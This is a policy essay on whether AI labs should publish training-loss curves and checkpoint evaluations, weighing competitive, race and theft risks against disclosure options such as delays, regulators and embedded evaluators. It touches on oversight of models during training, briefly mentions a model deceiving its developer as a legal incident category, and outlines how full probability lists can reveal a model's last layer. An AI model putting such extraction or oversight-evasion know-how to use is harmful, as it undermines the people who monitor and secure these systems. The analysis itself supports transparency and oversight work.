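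Labs' past losses can serve as a baseline for a limit if the labs publish them and fix the test text, the unit and the moment of measurement before negotiating it. If a lab's loss later stopped falling just above the limit while its base models kept improving on tests that require an immediate answer, outsiders would have good reason to suspect that the lab was distorting its loss. Without the earlier record, they would have little to compare the new losses with. Once a limit was in force, self-reported losses would no longer be enough, and an independent evaluator would need to take the measurements.

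Published records could also help outsiders check other kinds of slowdown. Anthropic has said it will delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. A dated loss curve from within the run would show when the declared run began, which a chart with one final loss per model can't. The curve couldn't rule out another, secret run.

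## The competitive and security objections

Publishing losses doesn't commit a lab to any limit on them, but the lab may still have reasons to keep them private. Competitors might copy its methods or race harder, and thieves might learn which of its models to steal. The late 2026 releases from OpenAI and Anthropic are weak evidence about these risks because each gave only one final loss per model. Loss curves from within a run or checkpoint evaluations would reveal different information.

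### Technical secrets

The argument from trade secrets has three premises:

1. Training records contain traces of the methods a lab used.
2. Competitors can work out some of those methods from the published figures.
3. This would save them time and money at the publishing lab's expense.

Labs have taken this argument seriously. According to 机器之心, frontier labs long treated the loss curve as one of their most sensitive secrets because it reflects the quality of their data, architecture and algorithms. OpenAI gave competition as a reason for omitting most technical details from its GPT-4 report. Pachocki writes that deciding to publish OpenAI's losses "took some consideration" because doing so gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for publishing them despite the real disadvantage to itself. Neither Pachocki nor Mowshowitz estimates how large that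 disadvantage is.

A within-run loss curve would give competitors much more to work with than a final loss, but most of its features have several possible causes:

| What the curve shows | Likely cause | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| A faster fall near the end | The lab lowered the learning rate | It switched to cleaner text |
| A sudden, lasting step in the training loss | The lab changed the mix of text | It moved to longer documents |
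| A bend in the held-out loss | The lab changed the learning rate | It changed the batch size, as Bloomberg did |
| A spike that fades | Training became unstable | The model met an unusual batch of text |
| A stretch that appears twice | Engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint | The logging software failed |

A lab could hide most of the sudden steps by publishing only the loss on a fixed held-out text. It could hide restarts by cutting out the abandoned stretches. Either choice would protect its methods but make the record less useful to everyone else.

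The learning-rate schedule leaves an especially clear mark. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, found a formula that predicts the whole curve from the schedule:

L(t) = L₀ + A·S(t)^(−α) − R(t)

L(t) is the loss at step t, and S(t) is the sum of the learning rates up to that step. R(t) is the extra reduction in loss that comes from lowering the learning rate. L₀, A and α are constants, and R(t) contains four more. After fitting all seven to at most three training runs, Luo and colleagues accurately predicted the loss curves for schedules they hadn't used in the fit. They also used the formula to design a new schedule, which beat the usual ones in a test on a model with 400 million weights.

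A competitor would have to work backwards from the curve to the schedule. Luo and colleagues didn't attempt this, and it is harder. Their rough first version of R(t) shows why:

extra reduction ≈ B × (peak learning rate − current learning rate)

If a competitor sees an extra loss reduction of 0.05, the lab might have cut the learning rate by 0.0002 if B is 250, or by 0.0001 if B is 500. The competitor could estimate B by training a similar model, but only if it already knew enough about the lab's model to build one. It could more easily recognise the general type of schedule, since a long steady stretch followed by a steep drop looks different from a gradual decline. That would help the competitor little, because both types are well known and Luo and colleagues have published their improved schedule.

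The overall shape of the curve could give away something more valuable, which is how the lab balanced model size against the amount of text. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained small models of several sizes. They subtracted the unavoidable loss from each curve, then rescaled it so that both the training time and the remaining loss ended at 1. When they had balanced size and text well, the curves for all sizes fell almost exactly on top of one another. With a constant learning rate, this shared shape follows from the scaling law:

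ℓ(x) = (r·x^(−b) + 1) / (r + 1)

Here x is the fraction of the run completed, ℓ is the avoidable loss relative to its final value, and b is the scaling law's exponent for text. The ratio r is the final penalty for limited text divided by the penalty for limited model size.

With the constants Epoch AI recovered for Chinchilla, r is 0.92, and the avoidable loss a tenth of the way through the run would be 63% above its final value. If DeepMind had trained the same model on ten times as much text, r would be 0.40 and the avoidable loss at that point would be 38% above its final value. In principle, a competitor could tell the two runs apart even if the lab removed the units from the horizontal axis.

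In practice, the competitor would first need to know the unavoidable loss. If it underestimated that loss by 6%, Chinchilla's curve would look like the curve of the model with ten times the text at the same point. Nobody outside OpenAI has a good estimate of the unavoidable loss on OpenAI's private code, so using a private test text gives a lab considerable protection. The formula also stops working once the learning rate starts to fall, because each schedule gives the loss curve a different shape.

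Loss curves for models of several sizes would reveal more. When Qiu and colleagues deliberately scaled the learning rate badly, the rescaled curves separated even among small models whose final losses were almost identical. Competitors could compare curves this way to judge how well a lab scales up its models, though they wouldn't learn which settings the lab had used. Outside researchers could use the same test to find problems that don't show up in final losses. The test may work less well at the frontier, because the models in these experiments that were built like language models had only 10 million to 80 million weights and were trained on small images and chess games. Marin's largest model has more than 6,000 times as many weights.

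### Efficiency and the compute axis

If the horizontal axis shows compute, the curve also reveals how efficiently the lab trains. Suppose a lab reaches a certain loss after 10²⁶ operations, and a competitor's scaling law predicts that the competitor would need 3 × 10²⁶ to reach the same loss on the same text. The competitor would know that the other lab's methods were about three times as efficient as its own. This information is commercially important. Tenobrus, the METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, believes better compute efficiency accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

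Knowing about the gap wouldn't show the competitor how to close it, but would give it good reason to look harder for a way. The estimate could also be wrong. Developers often train a small model on more text than is ideal for the training compute, because small models are cheaper to run. A competitor that ignored this would underestimate how good the lab's methods were.

OpenAI left compute off its chart. Anthropic was slightly more open. McCandlish gave an upper bound of 10²⁶ operations, from which competitors could infer that matching most of Anthropic's 2026 models would not require an enormous training run. Anthropic had a policy reason to disclose the bound because, according to 机器之心, it has argued since June 2026 for lowering the legal threshold for large developers to 10²⁵.

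### What a final loss gives away

One final loss per model doesn't show restarts, changes of data or the learning-rate schedule. Competitors also can't directly compare OpenAI's figures with their own, because they don't have the test text. But they can see whether OpenAI's pretraining is still improving. Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham, estimated from no more than 13 numbers that OpenAI's losses had begun falling about seven times faster. A company unsure whether to spend more on pretraining could take this as evidence that it should.

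The atomic bomb is an extreme example of how useful it can be to know that something works. After August 1945, every government knew that such a weapon was possible. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what AI developers can learn from that period, describes how the United States published a detailed official account of the project, the Smyth Report, five days after dropping the first bomb. The report omitted the weapon's design but described several ways to produce its fissile material, and Soviet officials soon published a Russian translation. A lab that publishes only final losses reveals that its approach works, but does not provide anything like the report's technical chapters.

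A rule covering every lab would also give each lab access to the others' records in return for its own. OpenAI received Anthropic's record 12 days after publishing its own. The exchange wouldn't be equal, though. The leading lab would probably reveal more than it learned, and a developer not subject to the rule could read everyone else's records while publishing nothing.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a broader economic objection. Companies invest in research partly because they can keep the results to themselves, so a rule that forced them to share could reduce investment. This is a good argument against making labs publish their methods, but a much weaker one against publishing final losses, which let competitors see that an idea worked without letting them use it. Bostrom also notes that openness benefits the companies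 that practice it, because researchers like to work where they can build a reputation and managers can compare their own teams' work with outside standards.

### Whether publication would intensify the race

Publication could be dangerous even if competitors learned nothing technical from it. This argument also has three premises:

1. Published records tell labs how far ahead or behind they are.
2. A lab that believes the race is close will take more risks to win it.
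3. A careless winner could cause a disaster that harms everyone.

Bostrom distinguishes openness about methods from openness about capabilities. If every lab has the same algorithms, the leader has only a small lead and may be overtaken if it spends, say, six months making its system safe. Openness about capabilities doesn't equalise the labs in this way, but Bostrom thinks its effect is mixed because it helps governments and the public prepare but might make the race worse. Final losses and test scores mainly reveal capabilities, while loss curves with detailed axes begin to reveal methods.

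The idea that such information could worsen a race comes from a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so lowering safety always helps a team win. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The teams' enmity, e, is 0 if they don't mind losing to a safe rival and 1 if they consider that as bad as a disaster.

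A higher μ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Each team knows only its own capability | Both teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 19% | 23% |

When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3 when enmity is 1 and 0.6 when it is 0.5. Sharing information makes the race more dangerous in two of the four cases, safer in one, and no different in the other. Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk is always lowest when teams don't know their own capabilities, but labs that test their own models can't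 avoid knowing theirs.

The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. In their version, two states compete, and the first state's chance of winning is:

P = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. k₁ and k₂ are the two states' performance after subtracting what they spend on safety, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. If the first state leads by 0.5, its chance of winning is 62% when m is 1 and more than 99% when m is 10.

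Emery-Xu and colleagues found that publishing capabilities leads states to compete less if it shows they are far apart, but to cut back sharply on safety if it shows they are close. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private information. This largely reverses the earlier paper's warning.

The main disagreement is over whether the frontier AI race is that decisive. Ordinary business competition isn't, because a company with the second-best model can still sell it. But if AI begins to build better AI, a lead of a few months could become permanent. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect a race to be more decisive when developers can clearly see how effort leads to success, for example when they are improving an existing technology. Pretraining partly fits that description, since labs can forecast the loss of a large run from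 smaller ones, though they can't forecast new methods nearly as well.

The labs probably learned little about one another from the 2026 releases. By Anthropic's own measure, the best released models from OpenAI and Anthropic were already just three points apart, and the two companies' losses aren't directly comparable. The main thing each learned was that the other had a stronger model in reserve. A shared test would measure the gap between labs much more precisely. That would help regulators, but it would also strengthen the race argument if the labs turned out to be close.

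Information can also remove false fears. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But correcting a false belief doesn't always slow a race. American politicians worried in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had very few, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

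OpenAI's record could have had either effect, depending on when it was published. At the end of 2025, the plateau in its losses might have eased the pressure on competitors, but by November 2026 the record showed rapid progress. Labs would probably prefer to publish when rapid progress makes them look strong, but a fixed timetable would remove that choice.

So far there is no sign that OpenAI's figures made Anthropic rush. Eight days after they appeared, Dario Amodei announced the delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of Anthropic's next frontier model, and 机器之心 reports that the company will use the time to work on alignment and on protecting its weights. The figures may have had nothing to do with that decision, and a few weeks is too short to judge their effect on the race. At the pace Anthropic's losses had been falling since April, they would fall by about 0.005 in six weeks.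 That is less than half of the 0.012 by which the loss of its best internal model is already below that of its best released one. Competitors can make the same calculation, which might reassure them that the delay is real or encourage them to use it to catch up.

### What a thief could learn

The security argument concerns the weights, even though the proposal would keep them private:

1. Published figures show which unreleased models are strongest and when they became dangerous.
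2. Thieves put more effort into stealing models that they know are valuable.
3. Publication therefore makes theft more likely.

Knowing that Anthropic's best internal model has a loss of 0.225 doesn't let anyone break into a computer or run the model, which would require its weights. But the figure helps thieves identify a model worth stealing. Before Kaplan's post, outsiders could only guess whether Anthropic had a much better model than the ones it sold.

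A hypothetical example shows how confirming that a model exists could prompt an attack. Suppose a model better than any on sale would be worth $100 million to a spy agency, and an attack would cost $35 million and have a 50% chance of success. If the agency thinks there is only a 50% chance that the lab has such a model, the attack's expected value is $25 million, less than its cost. Once the lab confirms that the model exists, the expected value doubles to $50 million and the attack becomes worthwhile.

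The risk is theoretical, because there is no known case of a thief using a published loss or test score to choose which model to steal. Governments capable of such a theft probably already assume that leading labs have unreleased models, and anyone who gets deep into a lab's network can look for the best model there. Publishing a final loss therefore probably adds little risk.

Publishing checkpoint evaluations during training is more worrying. In the earlier example of a model that gains a hacking skill on day 60, thieves would learn from a result published on day 75 that they don't need to wait for the finished model. Any checkpoint from about day 60 onward is worth stealing, and the lab may be guarding its checkpoints less carefully than it would a finished model. Delaying publication, or telling only a regulator at first, would give the lab time to improve its security.

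The details of an evaluation can be more dangerous than the score. A lab can report that a checkpoint solved 40% of a set of hacking problems without explaining how to solve any of them. If it published the model's full answers, it could give readers working attacks.

Companies can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Loss figures and summary scores contain no answers to train on. A company might use them to choose the best model to copy, but it can already use public benchmarks to compare released models, and outsiders can't normally query unreleased ones.

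Full lists of next-token probabilities are riskier to release than average losses because they can reveal part of the model itself. A model's last layer might turn 10,000 internal numbers into a score for each of 200,000 tokens. However many passages the model reads, those scores can vary in only 10,000 independent ways, so someone who collects more than 10,000 complete lists can work out how many internal numbers there are. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method to find that number for several OpenAI models. For two small ones, they recovered the entire last layer for less than $20. An outside evaluator who checks a lab's loss by asking for complete probabilities should therefore keep them confidential and publish only the average loss.

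Secrecy can also weaken security. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in a 1989 essay that secrecy does more harm than good over the long term in technological competition. *thoughts on the weapon of openness*, a later discussion of his essay, quotes his definition of openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions". This definition is a useful test for training records, since legislators need to know whether a lab has an unreleased model with dangerous skills but don't need its learning-rate schedule. However, Kantrowitz was comparing the long-run performance of societies, so his argument doesn't settle whether a lab should reveal a dangerous skill before it has secured the weights.

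### Competition and securities law

Competition authorities tend to be more suspicious of private exchanges between rivals than of public announcements, because customers can use public announcements too. A lab that publishes its losses for everyone therefore probably faces less legal risk than labs that share them only with one another. An agreement to stop at a common limit would be riskier than either, since competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. Live loss figures for an unreleased model could also help competitors guess when it will launch, even though losses aren't prices or sales plans.

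Anthropic has been a listed company since November 2026, so it also has to consider US securities law. If a loss figure could affect the share price, the company generally can't give it to selected investors first, and employees can't trade on it before it is public. The company can usually share the figure with an evaluator who has agreed to keep it confidential. Publishing a live loss curve would be awkward because investors might react to a spike that engineers fix within hours. But the law against misleading investors gives the company an extra reason not to publish a false figure. No known ruling applies any of these rules to a training loss.

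### Which records reveal the most

The table ranks the records by how much they would probably help a competitor train a better model, from least to most. The ranking would be different for thieves, because a competitor would learn little about training methods from scores on dangerous skills, but those scores are the most useful record for choosing which weights to steal.

| Rank | Record | What a competitor learns | What a thief learns |
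|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Final losses with dates, on private text | Whether pretraining is still improving, and how fast | Whether a stronger unreleased model exists |
| 2 | Final losses on a shared text | How far apart the labs' base models are | Which lab has the best base model |
| 3 | Summary scores for checkpoints | Which skills appear at which stage | When a dangerous skill appeared, and which checkpoints have it |
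| 4 | Within-run loss curve without compute | Stability, possible restarts and the general type of schedule | Roughly when the run will finish, if the curve is live |
| 5 | Within-run loss curve against absolute compute | How efficiently the lab trains | How much it would cost to train a similar model instead of stealing one |
| 6 | Losses from many runs, with model sizes and token counts | The lab's scaling law and the best balance of size and text | Little more |
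| 7 | Full logbook, with settings and data mix | Much of the training recipe | Possibly details of the lab's computer systems |
| 8 | Checkpoint weights | A working model to study, copy and train further | Nothing, because there is no longer any need to steal it |

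## Options between secrecy and full publication

Frontier labs already have to disclose some information about their models, but no major US or EU rule requires them to publish training losses or test scores from unfinished models. Lawmakers could require such disclosure, or labs could do it voluntarily, without making every record public immediately.

### What labs must already disclose

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they launch a model above the threshold, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They must also report to the state's Office of Emergency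 Services, normally every three months, with "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use".

That last duty is the most likely to cover a model before launch. But the public can't obtain the summaries through a records request, and the law doesn't mention training loss or require labs to test any particular checkpoint. A sudden gain in a dangerous skill also wouldn't count as a "critical safety incident", which labs must report within 15 days. That term covers events such as a death caused by loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

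Other governments are watching how California applies the law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the state's choices will have global effects. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It uses the same compute threshold but gives labs 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires labs to publish losses.

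The EU's AI Act covers more of the training process, though most of the information goes to regulators. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will, so the notice may be due before training ends. The developer must also document the model, "including its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation", and give this to the EU's AI Office on request. The Act lists compute and training time among the required contents, but not loss. The developer must also publish a summary of the training text.

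Labs can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), though Meta declined to sign it. The code comes closer than any other rule to requiring checkpoint evaluations. Labs that sign its safety chapter agree to run quick tests at "appropriate trigger points" during development, which they can define by the training compute used so far. They also agree to send the AI Office a full report on the model by launch. They need to publish only a summary, and only if the public needs it to assess or reduce the risks.

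The White House Accord of September 2026 calls for internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training as well as deployment, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee would check those controls. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes a promise to ensure that AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

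The Accord had no deadlines until December. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies must have minimum standards for their controls and will aim to hold a board review. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies haven't promised to publish the results of their monitoring.

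AI companies had made a looser promise two years earlier in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training", which lets each company decide when testing is appropriate.

| Rule | Training losses | Tests during training |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not mentioned | No specific duty, but risk summaries sent to the state may draw on them |
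| RAISE Act | Not mentioned | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act | Not listed, but compute and training time are | Regulators can ask for evaluation results |
| EU Code of Practice | No duty to publish | Labs must run them at points they choose |
| White House Accord | No duty to publish | Labs must monitor capabilities, but needn't publish the results |

### The 10²⁶ threshold

A training chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that speed, 30,000 chips would take about 96 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. The number became important in US policy through President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Caputo explains that the order also set a threshold for the size of data centres, and that officials meant to replace both with better definitions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state laws kept the number.

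SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as pretraining, toward its compute threshold. A model trained with 7 × 10²⁵ operations of pretraining and 4 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning is therefore over the threshold, even though neither stage exceeds it alone. The law also covers developers that intend to pass the threshold, so it can apply from the first day of a run.

Capable models can stay below the compute threshold, as most of Anthropic's did in 2026. Once a lab has trained one model above 10²⁶ operations, it must have a framework, but it must issue launch reports only for models above the threshold. A disclosure rule for losses and checkpoint scores could avoid this problem by covering every large run at any company that has a frontier model, including runs below the threshold.

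### What companies disclose voluntarily

Companies don't disclose much about training beyond what the law requires. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers out of 100 on how much they reveal. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41, down from 58 in 2024. Changes to the questions may explain part of the drop, but some companies did become much less open, such as Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

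Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. OpenAI and Anthropic took a small step toward openness in late 2026 by releasing final losses, but neither published a curve showing how loss changed during the run, or checkpoint evaluations, with them.

### Publishing after a delay

The simplest compromise is to publish everything after a delay. Since 2010, for example, US law has required the Federal Reserve to name the banks that borrow from its discount window, a source of short-term loans, about two years after each loan. Naming a bank immediately might panic its depositors, but the public still learns who borrowed.

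Delaying publication preserves nearly all the scientific value of training records, since a scaling law fitted to year-old losses is as sound as one fitted to new ones. It also meets most of the security objection, because the lab has months to protect a checkpoint before thieves learn that it was worth stealing. Rivals still get the information, but training recipes become less valuable as methods improve.

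The main cost is that the public can't react in time. If OpenAI had been publishing its losses with a one-year delay, readers in November 2026 would have seen only the plateau. The break that METR found in February 2026 wouldn't have started to show until February 2027. The faster AI improves, the more a delay hides:

| Delay | Fall in loss hidden at OpenAI's old pace | Fall in loss hidden at the new pace |
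|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.006 | 0.039 |
| 6 months | 0.011 | 0.078 |
| 12 months | 0.022 | 0.156 |

At the new pace, a 12-month delay would hide more progress than OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A delay of three to six months, ending early if the model launches, would be much more useful. Labs have to fix the length in advance, or they will publish good results sooner than bad ones.

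### Publishing less detail

A lab could instead publish promptly but round the figures or leave out the units. Here are some of OpenAI's final losses rounded to the nearest 0.05:

| Model | Published loss | Rounded loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 | 0.913 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 0.90 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 0.90 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 0.75 |
| Internal model | 0.732 | 0.75 |

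The rounded column still shows the plateau and the drop in 2026, the most important news in the release, but it hides that OpenAI had a better model in reserve. Hiding this would make the figures less useful to thieves, but also to regulators, who have good reason to want to know about unreleased models.

The same rounding would hide nearly two years of Anthropic's progress, because Claude 1 (0.313) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.279) would both become 0.30. Each lab would need its own rounding rule, or all labs would need to use a shared test. Rounding would also give a lab just below a cutoff a reason to nudge its measurement upwards, since it would have to report a loss of 0.724 as 0.70 but could report 0.726 as 0.75.

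Leaving out units works better on the compute axis. If a lab states compute relative to one of its own models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, readers can see how steeply loss falls without learning the absolute amount of compute.

Dean and Larsen propose that companies keep computing logs, publish only the share of compute that went to each broad use, and show auditors the details. Labs could similarly publish rounded losses while an auditor checks the exact figures. Without an auditor, rounding makes a false figure harder to notice.

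### Publishing when a model crosses a threshold

In October 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who disagreed about how dangerous AI was likely to be, made four proposals in *Time*. Labs would tell the public when they first saw a major new capability in a model, even if the model was still in development. They would also publish the goals and values they trained their models to have and their arguments that the models were safe, and they would protect employees who reported problems.

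California's law later protected whistleblowers and required summaries of risk assessments at launch. It left out the proposal most relevant to checkpoint evaluations, which was to announce new capabilities during development.

An announcement of this kind gives the public the most urgent fact and almost nothing else. Rivals learn that a skill is achievable but don't see a loss curve or compute figure. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement that a model might have reached "Critical" cyber capability was similar, although OpenAI chose when to make it.

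One remaining problem is that Kokotajlo and Ball would have let each lab's own safety plan define a major capability. A lab with high thresholds or weak tests would rarely have to announce anything, and readers might take its silence as reassurance. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US government agencies instead set common hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and publish them within six months. Another problem is that a lab's checkpoints could be stolen if it announces a capability before securing them.

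A lab could also register a loss forecast before a run and be required to report any loss more than 3% below it. Marin's runs have come within 1% of their forecasts, so a 3% gap would be unusual for a lab that forecasts equally well. The cause might be a bug or test text that leaked into the training data, but either would be worth finding.

OpenAI has suggested a trigger based on the stage of training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's guidelines were only a first version, and it called full safety cases, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation, an aspiration. If the documentation had to include the final pretraining loss and the latest checkpoint scores, developers would at least have to record them in a standard form before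 the run continued.

### Telling regulators or vetted researchers

Biden's executive order required developers to tell the federal government about planned or ongoing training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. It showed that a government could ask for information during a run, though it was in force for less than 15 months. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed sharing such information more widely.

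The current US approach focuses on finished models. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), a June 2026 order encourages developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators access to a model 30 days before release. Earlier drafts proposed 90 days. Unlike a loss curve, access lets officials run their own tests, but it comes too late to affect pretraining and doesn't apply to models used only inside the lab.

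The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants to pay more attention to the development stage. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge while labs are still developing their models. But AISI says it isn't trying to impose requirements, so it would depend on labs to share their records voluntarily.

Confidential reporting to a regulator preserves early warning and meets both the competitive and the security objections, provided the regulator doesn't leak the data. It loses most of the scientific benefit, because a regulator has little reason to refit scaling laws. Sharing the data with vetted researchers would recover some of that benefit. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires large online platforms to give approved researchers access to internal data to study certain risks, and a similar scheme could cover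 training records.

Regulators also need the staff to interpret what they receive and the power to act on it. A state office that got a worrying loss curve under SB 53 couldn't order the lab to stop training.

### Putting outside evaluators inside the lab

Embedded evaluators work at the company and can see far more than a written report would show. Amodei voluntarily committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, then included them among five principles for future AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The usual precedent is banking supervision, where some supervisors work alongside a bank's own staff.

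Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work with access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. Anthropic chose evaluators over publication because some information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Seven weeks later it published its final losses, so it evidently didn't consider all training information equally sensitive.

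METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, lists the confidential material METR received: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. By October METR had much deeper access, though Anthropic had the right to redact the resulting report and did so heavily.

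METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Readers therefore know roughly how much was left out.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify it.

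These are strong objections to relying on METR to stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous. They matter less for checking a loss or a checkpoint score, because a second evaluator could repeat the measurement and would probably notice if the first result was false. The redaction right is the bigger obstacle to using evaluators in place of publication. A lab could agree in advance never to redact certain figures, such as the final loss and scores on an agreed set of hazard tests.

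Evaluators keep more of the safety benefit than any other private arrangement, because they can ask engineers why a loss fell instead of guessing from a curve. They are also expensive. Putting six in each of the Accord's six companies would take 36 experts, and the labs would be competing to hire most of them.

### One training run under each option

Suppose a lab is halfway through a four-month pretraining run. It had forecast a loss of 0.74 at this point, but the loss is 0.71. In the same week, a briefly fine-tuned checkpoint solves 45% of a set of hacking problems, up from 10% a month earlier. That score passes the lab's threshold for dangerous cyber skills. Pretraining ends two months later with a loss of 0.69. Staff begin using the model in the third month after the test result, and the lab launches it in the fifth.

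The table shows who would know what under each option. Existing US rules apply in every row, and the lab's previous best model had a loss of 0.76.

| Option | After one week | After three months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing US rules only | Only the lab knows | California may have a summary of risks from internal use | The public has a summary of the launch tests |
| Six-month delay, or until launch if sooner | Only the lab knows | No change from existing rules | The public has the loss curve and all the checkpoint scores, with dates |
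| Rounded figures every quarter | Only the lab knows | The public sees the best loss go from 0.75 to 0.70 and the hacking rating from "medium" to "high" | The public has a year of rounded figures |
| Public notice within five days of crossing a threshold | The public knows that an unreleased model has dangerous cyber skills | The public knows little more | The public also has the launch tests |
| Confidential reports to a regulator | The regulator has the curve and the scores | The regulator also has results for the finished base model | The public has only the launch tests |
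| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators have the records and can question the engineers | The public may have a first report, with redactions | The public has further reports and the launch tests |

In the first week, it matters most whether the lab is guarding its checkpoints well enough, and a regulator or an embedded evaluator can ask about that privately. A public notice puts more pressure on the lab but also alerts thieves, so a rule could give the lab 30 days to improve its security before the notice goes out. The public would still learn of the skill about a month before pretraining ended.

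The loss could fall below its forecast because of better methods, cleaner text, or test files that leaked into the training data. The evaluators are better placed than the regulator to find the cause because they could look at that week's changes themselves instead of writing to the lab and waiting for a reply.

By the third month, the lab's own employees are using a model with dangerous skills. The public could learn from rounded figures that the lab's best model had improved, but not that the improvement was a surprise. The surprise should make people worry about whether the lab can predict its next model. To see that the improvement was unexpected, readers need the lab's forecast, a record of when the lab made it, and the result.

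After a year, researchers with the delayed records could check whether the loss fell before the hacking skill appeared or at the same time. If it fell two weeks earlier, other labs might treat an unexpected drop as a reason to run extra tests, although one case couldn't show that the pattern was reliable. Readers with only the launch documents would see that the finished model was good at hacking, but couldn't tell that it had already been good at it five months earlier.
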